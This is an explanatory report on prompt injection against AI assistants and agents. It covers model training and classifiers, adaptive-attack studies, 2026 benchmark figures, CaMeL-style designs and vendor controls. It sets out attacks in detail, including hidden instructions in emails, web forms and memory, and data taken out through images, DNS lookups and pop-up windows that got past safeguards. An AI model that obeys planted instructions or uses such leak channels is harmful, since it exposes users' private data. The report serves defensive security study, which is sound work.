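Most of the researchers in these disputes work for companies that sell security products, including PromptArmor, Varonis, Tenable and FireTail. This gives them a commercial reason to make flaws sound alarming and to choose well-known products. Their estimates of the danger therefore call for more caution than their claims that the attacks worked. Anthropic itself confirmed the Cowork route, and Atlassian fixed the flaw that Varonis reported.

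## How much of the problem can the model itself fix?

Training can make a model much less likely to follow planted instructions, but the benefit depends on how good the attacker is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an automated attacker succeeded in under 3% of its attempts against another model, Claude Opus 5. A better-trained version of the same attacker succeeded in 91% of its attempts on the same tasks.

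### Training and screening

Developers first tried to teach models whose instructions take priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the developer's system message above the user's messages, and both above tool outputs such as retrieved web pages. They generated training examples in which a lower-ranked instruction was either compatible with a higher-ranked one or in conflict with it. When the two conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For web pages, they taught it to ignore every instruction. GPT-3.5 trained this way resisted attacks much better, including some types missing from its training.

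This training changes how a model tends to respond to instructions, but it doesn't give the model a separate channel for data. The model still has to work out where each passage came from, and Ye and colleagues found that models rely heavily on style to do so. Many current products also need the model to follow some instructions in outside content. A programming agent, for example, often has to follow the set-up guide in a project's files because the user asked it to, so it must judge which instructions the user would want it to follow. An attacker can write malicious instructions that look like ones the user would want followed.

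Models now follow the ranking almost perfectly when the attacker is the user, but less reliably when the attack is in outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported this gap for GPT-5.6. The gap remained in October, when OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Sol. That model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

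Adversarial training adds an automated attacker, a language model that writes injections and is rewarded when the target model obeys them. The developer then trains the target to finish the user's task despite the injections, and the attacker looks for new ones. Formally, the developer looks for model parameters θ that minimise the largest loss L(θ, a) over every attack a in some set A. In practice, A contains only the attacks the attacker found with the computing power it had, so the training gives no assurance about any others.

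OpenAI described such an attacker in a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser. The attacker could try an injection on a simulated copy of the browser's agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the text before using it. One attack it found was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation when the user asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used attacks like this to train the next version of the agent.

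Developers also add classifiers, which are separate trained systems that screen text before the model acts on it or screen the model's actions before the software carries them out. Anthropic's "prompt injection probes" check tool results for text that looks like a planted instruction, and its auto mode setting adds a classifier that blocks tool calls it flags as dangerous. Anthropic points out that an attack has to get past both. But a classifier doesn't make the model any harder to manipulate, and it can fail on unfamiliar wording, as Microsoft's did in EchoLeak.

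A classifier also has to let legitimate text through. If one email in 100,000 contains an injection and a classifier wrongly flags one legitimate email in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack. A vendor can make the classifier less sensitive to avoid annoying users, but it will then miss more attacks.

### Attackers that adapt

Many defences looked strong until somebody designed an attack specifically for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero, but the original tests generally used a fixed list of known attacks, or automated attacks that took no account of the defence.

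Nasr and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. Some attacks used the model's internal gradients, which show how a small change to the text would affect the output. Others used reinforcement learning or a search that kept the most promising candidates and varied them. They also ran a competition with about 500 human attackers. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the human attackers got past all of them. The defences included special prompts, retrained models and classifiers, so the failures were not limited to one approach. Meta-SecAlign, one of the retrained models, later did badly in *SecPO*'s adaptive tests as well.

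The study shows that a defence's low attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how it will perform against a determined attacker. Anthropic now cites the study as a reason for testing with attackers that adapt. Nasr and colleagues didn't measure how often criminals succeed against commercial products. They mostly tested defences one at a time, while a vendor can combine several, and their attackers had more time and information than many criminals would.

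### The 2026 figures

The most detailed recent results are for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026. Fable 5.1 is the general-access version of a model that Anthropic also offers to vetted customers, with fewer restrictions, as Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for Astra. These results may not hold for the models' successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

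Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, supplied two of the tests that Anthropic used. The first is a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan built it with AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Contestants in public competitions wrote the attacks, and Gray Swan chose ones that worked on several models. The scenarios include stealing private data, destroying data and making unwanted payments. The second test uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the scenarios it is later scored on.

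| Test and model | Attempts | What the attacks were adapted to | Attack success without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark (coding, tool use, computer use), Fable 5.1 | 1, 10 and 15 | Other models; fixed list | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% | No figure |
| The same benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | Other models; fixed list | 9.2% on the public service, which may include safeguards | No separate figure |
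| Coding, Shade, Fable 5.1 | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | These scenarios and earlier Claude models | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade, Fable 5.1 | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | These scenarios, with longer and more varied training | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use through the screen, Shade, Fable 5.1 | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | These scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser use, Fable 5.1 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |
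| OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra | Average per query | Attacks from an automated attacker, GPT-Red | 0.21%; OpenAI doesn't state whether safeguards were on | No separate figure |

These rows don't form a ranking of models. The Gray Swan percentages are the chance that at least one of the stated number of attempts succeeds, while the Shade and browser percentages are the share of all attempts that succeed. The attackers also differ in skill and the tasks in difficulty. Even within the Gray Swan benchmark, conditions weren't quite equal, because Gray Swan tested Claude without injection-specific safeguards and, as Anthropic understands it, tested other companies' models as the public receives them. With that caveat, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result among other companies' models, and between 24% and 53% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts against most of the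 rest.

OpenAI reports that Astra's resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. But OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, and a model may do better against an attacker it has practised with than against an unfamiliar one. OpenAI addressed this problem in one of its jailbreak tests by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models score too well on them for the results to distinguish between models.

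A success rate counts trivial and serious attacks equally. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. With a different set of tasks, the same 2.64% success rate could have meant much worse harm.

### What a better attacker changed

The newest models have become much better at resisting fixed attacks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts had a 6.5% chance of success against Fable 5 and a 1.0% chance against Fable 5.1. No tool-use attack succeeded against Fable 5.1.

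The coding tests show that such a margin can disappear when the attacks get stronger. The first version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. On the same 40 scenarios, the stronger version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Someone choosing between these models on the first set of results would have picked the one that later did worse.

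Much of Fable 5.1's weakness to prompt injection in coding came from a different model. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and when a request triggers one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the first coding test, this happened to 95% of the requests that got a valid response. In the second, it happened to about 64%, and every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself in that test and followed none of the planted instructions.

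The result is encouraging for Fable 5.1's own training, but it doesn't show that the model is immune. The cybersecurity classifier had already diverted many of the requests, which may have included the stronger attacks. Users also get the whole system, including the older model. The classifier guards against one danger but made another attack easier, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

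The injection probes helped some models more than others. Against the stronger version of Shade, they cut the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% for Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% for Claude Sonnet 5. They made no difference for Fable 5.1 in the computer-use test, where it had failed in only two of 2,800 attempts without them. In the browser test, auto mode stopped all the attacks, but the attackers had developed them against an older model, so the result isn't evidence of how well auto mode would stop attacks designed to defeat it.

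Anthropic calls the stronger coding test a "highly permissive threat model" and doesn't expect such rates in practice. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may expose them. This argument is good for a company's custom-built agent but weaker for a mass-market assistant, because an attacker can open an account and practise on the same product in private. Rehberger did much the same for legitimate research when he kept rewriting his attack on Claude until it worked.

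The newer tests support the main conclusion of *The Attacker Moves Second*, even though the models are better. With its probes on, Fable 5.1 resisted 87% of the stronger attacker's attempts, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

### One per cent, a hundred times

If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a 1% success rate and 100 attacks, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

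Real attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reported a February 2026 test in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% by the eighth try. In the test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 57.1%.

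The first coding test of Fable 5.1 shows the same effect. If each attempt independently had a 9.26% chance of success, a scenario would have about a four-in-a-billion chance of withstanding 200 attempts, yet nine of the 40 scenarios did. Some tasks are much harder to hijack than others, and an attacker who sends variations on one idea may fail for the same reason each time. An average success rate hides both effects, so the formula can greatly overstate the danger to a particular user.

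It can also understate the danger, because attackers who see why an attempt failed can improve the next one, and they can reuse any text that works. The vendor may also learn from the first few attempts and block the attack.

Independence matters less when an attacker has many targets and doesn't care which of them leaks. In Anthropic's example, one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. If 10,000 people's assistants read a hostile email and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of leaks is 100, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If the outcomes are closely related, the likely result is either no leaks or a great many.

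### Should a vendor rely on the model?

The best reason to put the fix in the model is that it applies wherever the model is used. If a model ignores a hostile email, the data does not leak, whether the attacker planned to use an image, a calendar invitation or a route that the application's designers never thought of. In EchoLeak, for example, the Teams relay would have been harmless if the model had ignored the email. Resistance in the model also protects people who connect their own tools.

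Improving the model's judgement also helps against injections that leak nothing, such as the one hidden in a job applicant's CV. Vendors should therefore keep improving that judgement even if they can block every route for stealing data.

But a vendor that relies on the model alone must accept the remaining failures, and can't be sure that the next version will have fewer. When it came out, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but it scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests, according to Anthropic. In the first coding test with Shade, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.3% of attempts, a far lower rate than for the newer Fable 5.1. A customer who upgrades for a more capable assistant may therefore lose some protection without noticing.

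Customers can't easily check the protection themselves either. They can attack their own assistant and count the failures, but a clean result covers only the attacks they tried on the version they tested. Even specialists can get the test conditions wrong. Gray Swan found that some results it had labelled "without thinking" came from Claude models that had been reasoning before they answered, because a default setting had changed. By contrast, an engineer can read a rule that allows uploads only to the user's own account and confirm that the software enforces it.

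Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, wrote in August 2025 that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Attack success rates have fallen since then, but none of the tests above justifies calling a model secure in his sense, because each measures resistance only to a particular set of attackers.

OpenAI doesn't promise a complete fix, though it has a commercial interest in doing so. When it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". In a December post on Atlas, the company wrote that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering. Both statements predate GPT-6 Astra, but Astra's 99.79% doesn't contradict them.

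OpenAI took the comparison further in March 2026. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reported that the company now treats injection less as an input-filtering problem and more like an attempt to deceive a human employee. Employers train their staff to recognise fraud, but they also assume that somebody will eventually fall for it, so they don't let one person approve a large payment alone.

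## How much of the problem can the surrounding application fix?

An application can stop a leak even after an attacker has fooled the model, because the model only requests actions and the application's software carries them out. It can do so reliably if it decides based on facts that planted text can't change, such as where a message is going or whose account it uses. Such rules make an assistant less useful, though, and they do little against an attacker who sends data through a channel the user needs or who only wants to mislead the user.

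### Controls that hold when the model is fooled

In its July 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft calls a defence deterministic if its design guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even though the model's behaviour is partly random. Microsoft prefers such defences where it can build them, but says detecting injections deterministically is still an open research problem. The guarantees therefore have to come from limiting what a successful injection can do.

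Each of the main controls removes or weakens one of the conditions that a leak needs.

| Control | Condition it affects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Private data within reach | Any data the task needs |
| Egress control | A channel out | Every destination the rule permits |
| No automatic images or untrusted links | A channel out, through the user's screen | Tools that send data themselves |
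| Sandbox bound to one account | A channel out, through a permitted service | Other permitted services |
| Confirmation before an action | A channel out, at the moment of sending | Anything the user approves by mistake |
| Planning before reading untrusted text | The model's obedience, since planted text can't add steps | The values used in the planned steps |

Least privilege means giving an assistant only the access its task requires. A company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests restricting a shop's chatbot to one customer's data for the whole session, so that no wording could get it to change another customer's order. Least privilege mostly limits how much an attacker can take, because an assistant that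 answers questions about a mailbox still has to read the mailbox.

Egress control restricts where the product may send data, but a rule that checks only the traffic type or destination can still allow leaks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where an attacker can use an injected instruction to send sensitive data in a plausible message. Claude Cowork's sandbox had a similar gap until Anthropic bound it to the logged-in user's account.

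After Rehberger reported a data leak through images, Microsoft blocked the technique itself, so the block works regardless of what the planted text contains. Microsoft took similar steps against some untrusted links.

When a product must be able to send data, the application can ask the user for approval first. Copilot in Outlook drafts messages, but the user has to send them. This works only if the user can see what is wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an injection could hide stolen data in a draft as non-printing characters, which even a careful reader would miss. Reviewing a draft is also much harder by voice or on a smartwatch than on a desktop. The researchers also advise against skipping the review for internal mail. Such mail wouldn't take data outside the organisation, but an attacker could use it to ask an employee to ignore a security alert.

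### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose giving each agent a narrower job, so that any untrusted text it reads cannot trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
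|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, unless the user pastes it into the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
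| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and any models that read untrusted text | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Act through retrieved data, which stays in the input |

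A fixed plan is weaker protection than it sounds if its steps are flexible. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant tidying a user's files commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Neither seems dangerous, but planted text could still make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

The map-reduce pattern lets an attacker do much less. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no. An attacker who plants a malicious file can get it forwarded as an invoice, as they could with a fake invoice, but can't affect how the assistant treats any other file.

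Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan for an email and calendar assistant would rarely inconvenience the user, because incoming mail shouldn't normally decide which actions the assistant takes. But the plan doesn't protect what goes into each action. If the user is replying to the attacker, hidden text in the attacker's email could make the assistant search for extra information and encode it in the reply, while still following its plan to read, search and reply.

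### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a check on the data itself. Its capabilities are tags attached to data, unlike the tokens Hardy proposed for the compiler. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

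A "privileged" model reads this request and nothing else. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which in simplified form might be:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined_model("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(address, document)
```

Conventional software, called the interpreter, then runs the program line by line. When it reaches the second line, it gives the notes to a "quarantined" model, which can read text but has no tools. The interpreter stores that model's answer in a variable, and the privileged model never receives the answer.

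An attacker might add text to the notes. If the text tells the assistant to search the user's inbox for passwords, the quarantined model can't do so even if it tries to comply, and the program has no step that searches the inbox. A simpler attack is to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model then returns the wrong address, and the unchanged program would send the document there. Willison concedes that his 2023 proposal, the dual LLM pattern, had this flaw and that he learned of it from the CaMeL paper.

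CaMeL deals with the wrong address by tagging every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values depend on others, so it can trace the address to the notes. Before it runs `send_email`, it passes the call and its tags to a policy, a short Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The policy might allow the email only if the recipient is on the user's list of trusted addresses. The attacker's address isn't on the list, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it. No language model takes part in that decision, so rewording the text doesn't help the attacker.

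The policy would also interrupt the user if Bob really had a new address. An attacker who changed the document's title instead could make the assistant send Bob the wrong file. If the policy also checks who may read the document, Bob could receive only a file he was already allowed to see, which would be a nuisance but not a leak.

### CaMeL's results

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Later tests by other researchers support the claim about security, but CaMeL left many of the users' own tasks unfinished in those tests.

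*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, with and without its policies, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. They repeated each task three times. Some of the CaMeL runs under attack didn't finish, so the totals differ.

| Test | System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
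|---|---|---|---|
| Full AgentDojo | CaMeL, adapted | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | Randori | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 |

*SecureClaw* reports that its own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks in its comparison, about twice as many as CaMeL. The SecureClaw system lets the agent look at each result before choosing its next step, as agents usually do, and it allowed a small number of attacks.

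In the banking tests, turning the policies on removed the last successful attack but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the plan would never contain. Fixing the plan in advance generally stops those attacks without any policy. The policies can still be worth the lost tasks in practice, because AgentDojo's attacks are a fixed set, and an attacker who could guess the plan would target the values in it, which only the policies protect.

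*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows how the choice of attacks affects the result. It found that no attack from a selection of existing test cases succeeded, with or without a defence, because the underlying model was recent. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, let 7.5% of attacks through but kept task completion at 90%. Many users would prefer PromptArmor on those figures, but CaMeL's policies don't depend on recognising an attack.

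Some tasks fail under CaMeL because the user has asked for something the policy is meant to forbid. One banking task is to read a file and make the payment it describes. The file is untrusted, and the payment tool accepts only trusted values, so a strict policy must block the payment. Randori has an explicit exception for such cases, which lets its plan "endorse" a particular piece of outside data as acceptable before any outside data is read. This recovers some of the lost tasks, but both successful attacks on Randori exploited the exception by replacing the file's contents with a malicious payment request. The original evaluation of CaMeL had the same problem with a file that directed a payment, according to Garby and colleagues, and CaMeL's designers treat the case as outside what it protects against.

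CaMeL's guarantee also depends on tracking every way a secret can affect a decision. Garby and colleagues found a gap in how the interpreter handles branches. For example, a program might set a variable called `rich` to "true", then change it to "false" if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter never tags the variable as secret. But its value now reveals that the balance is high, and a later step could send an email that depends on it. They also found that CaMeL doesn't track the loop that retries a failed program, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret one bit at a time.

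CaMeL doesn't normally write its program from planted text, so an attacker would have trouble producing the code that these leaks need. But the leaks are faults in the part of the system that is supposed to provide certainty. Garby and colleagues wrote a machine-checked proof that their own interpreter has no gaps of this kind. The proof assumes that developers label data sources correctly, and endorsement weakens its guarantee.

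### CaMeL's successors

Most of the 2026 work on CaMeL tries to extend it beyond products built as a single agent with a tidy list of tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when several agents each use CaMeL and pass work to one another. In the test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send it.

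The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinating agent kept this instruction in a variable that their planners couldn't read. But the coordinating agent then inserted the summary containing it into the sentence it sent to the notification agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The notification agent's planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

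One fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one field for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 followed none of the 949 attacks even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't measure what the design adds for that model.

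CaMeL seems to reduce task success less as models improve. In a second benchmark, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate data field lowered those two models' success by less than one further point. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran this benchmark with the security policies switched off, and those policies caused most of the loss in the banking tests.

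CaMeL may also run part of a task before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues address this with CaMeLoT, which analyses the program before any tool runs and checks every path through it against the rules. If a path would break a rule, for example by messaging an untrusted recipient, the planner receives that path and tries to write a better program. The analysis simplifies loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe program.

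Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planner has to write its program before it sees the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens at once. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for AgentDojo. The best versions kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

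An attacker couldn't add new steps to these programs but could influence which branch they took. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. A policy can block email to a stranger, but a click has no fixed meaning to check. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defence against this kind of attack will be probabilistic.

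Hiding the list of installed tools from the planner, as some related designs do, has another drawback. *SPA* (2026) points out that a task then stops if the planner asks for a capability that no available tool provides.

### Layers in Microsoft's and OpenAI's products

Vendors combine controls of both kinds, because the deterministic ones remove features and the probabilistic ones sometimes fail. Microsoft starts by marking untrusted text, a technique it calls Spotlighting. The application puts random delimiters around the text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes all of it, for example in base64. The system prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything marked this way. A classifier called Prompt Shields scans for remaining injections and can alert the customer's security staff. Microsoft assumes some attacks will pass both layers, and relies on permissions, blocked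 channels and the user's approval to prevent harm.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. They made it look like a routine message about a company restructuring and used it to tell the assistant that it had authority to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one particular user request. OpenAI thinks filters usually miss messages like this because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

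OpenAI looks for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the model, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous when the attacker controls it. Its Safe Url feature is a control on the sink. If it detects that the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says that in most of the cases it knows of, the model's training had already made the attack fail.

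Lockdown Mode goes further by turning off or limiting the sinks: live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connectors and file downloads. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can read only copies of web pages stored in OpenAI's own network, so browsing sends no live request that an attacker could receive. Those copies may still contain hostile text. Administrators can also keep chosen apps available, and each of those apps needs its own check for ways to send data out.

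OpenAI says most users don't need the mode and aims it at people such as executives and security teams. Willison (2026) approves of it because it doesn't rely on an AI system that an attacker could also deceive. But he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI's own labels give this inference some support, since the company marks certain network features as "Elevated Risk" because the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the dangers.

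### When an ordinary flaw reopens a channel

A deterministic rule protects users only if the software enforces it everywhere. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that the security company Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode. The flaw was in a feature that displays a preview when a chat contains web page code.

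ChatGPT ran the preview inside nested frames, which are web pages embedded in other pages. It restricted what the frames could do and intercepted direct attempts to open a new window. But the frames' permissions still allowed pop-up windows and let those windows escape the restrictions. Check Point's researchers added another frame inside the preview and used it to reach a pop-up function that ChatGPT had not modified. The window this function opened could send chat data to an attacker. An attack could start with a crafted prompt, a shared chat or a malicious custom version of ChatGPT, and in the desktop application it could work without a click.

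OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, before the disclosure. The fault in the preview was in web code, so a model that resisted every injection wouldn't have fixed it. Another company, Parameter Labs, found a separate flaw in the same feature. That flaw let an attacker take over an account through a shared chat and one click.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a path to the public internet from the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT send out the user's messages and uploaded files through this path.

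SalesBleed, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce agents, combined an injection with a weakness in network controls. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at Zenity Labs hid instructions in a public web form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. Submitting the form created a customer record and required no account. When an agent later processed the record in its normal work, it followed the instructions and collected details such as company names and deal sizes.

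Salesforce removed links to untrusted addresses from the agent's output. Zenity got around this safeguard using DNS, the system that translates a website's name into a numerical address. In this kind of attack, the stolen data becomes part of the name. Looking up the name delivers the data to whoever runs the name server, even if no web page loads. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the link filter on 18 August.

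The repair closed the channel, but Zenity warned that the instructions could have requested anything the agent's record-query tool could access. Narrower permissions would have limited the loss before anyone knew about the DNS route. Like SalesBleed, the SearchLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot used ordinary flaws to get the data out.

These failures are a reason to doubt that a channel is closed just because a vendor has a rule against using it. But engineers can look for such faults with the methods they use on other web software.

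### Which leaks still depend on the model

An application can prevent a leak by completely removing one of the conditions a leak requires. An assistant that reads strangers' web pages but has no access to private data has nothing to leak. An assistant that reads private mail can't deliver it to an attacker if the software correctly blocks it from loading outside images, opening web addresses and sending messages. The application can also stop uploads to another person's account, as Anthropic's fix did.

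Many people want an assistant because it can send things. Suppose a user says, "Reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting", and the sender is the attacker. A rule about destinations will allow the reply because the user chose the recipient. Hidden text in the email may ask for more than the visible text does. CaMeL could block any passage that the sender isn't entitled to read, but a strict rule would also block a legitimate reply that drew on someone else's email. Preventing a leak then depends on the model ignoring the hidden request or the user noticing the extra information in the draft.

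Asking the user to approve more actions helps only up to a point. Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue among CaMeL's limitations, and Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself, despite two decades of work on application security. An application can reduce the burden on users by asking only when private data is about to leave, as Safe Url does, and by showing exactly what it would send.

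Even a tool that carries no text can leak private data. Microsoft describes a covert channel in which the attacker observes only whether the assistant used a tool. If planted text makes the assistant's use of the tool depend on a private fact, the attacker learns one bit each time. An application can prevent this by fixing the sequence of tool calls in advance, but only if the program doesn't branch on private data.

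Restricting where an application can send data does not stop an injection that aims to mislead the user. A planted sentence can make an assistant leave a warning out of a summary or recommend the attacker's hotel. If a separate model reads each document, a hostile document can't affect how the others are handled, but the assistant's account of that document may still be false. The user then depends on the model for an accurate answer, unless they open the original.

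## What does the classification change about disclosure and patching?

A vendor that accepts a leak as a security vulnerability normally fixes the product, agrees with the finder on when to publish, and then tells the public. If it treats the same leak as a model safety failure, it may use the report to train a later model, and the people whose data was at risk may never hear about it. Whether customers can find the leak in the CVE catalogue also depends on where the product runs. OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE identifiers to flaws on its own servers, while Microsoft has done so for several leaks in Copilot.

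### One leak, two routes

In December 2025 the security company Varonis told Microsoft that an attacker could steal data through the personal version of Copilot. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a chain of three flaws. A link could carry a prompt that Copilot ran as soon as the page loaded. The prompt could tell Copilot to search connected accounts, such as Gmail or Google Drive, and then fetch a web address that contained what it found. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text in the page could make it store the attacker's instructions in its memory, where they would affect every later conversation.

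Varonis discovered how to run a prompt automatically by asking Copilot why this was impossible. In one of its technical reasons, Copilot revealed an undocumented setting that made the attack work. A reviewer could have classified this as a model safety failure, since Copilot had disclosed too much and had obeyed text in a web page. Microsoft treated it as a security vulnerability, CVE-2026-24301, and released the fixes on 18 August 2026, about eight months after the report. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft made the fix on its servers, so users had nothing to install. TechRadar could not establish what Microsoft had changed.

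The table compares that route with the one a safety report typically takes.

| Stage | Security vulnerability | Model safety failure |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Goes to a security response team | Goes to a feedback form or a safety address |
| Waiting period | The finder keeps the details private until a fix is ready | Often no agreed date, because no specific fix is due |
| Remedy | A change to the product | An example for testing or training a later model |
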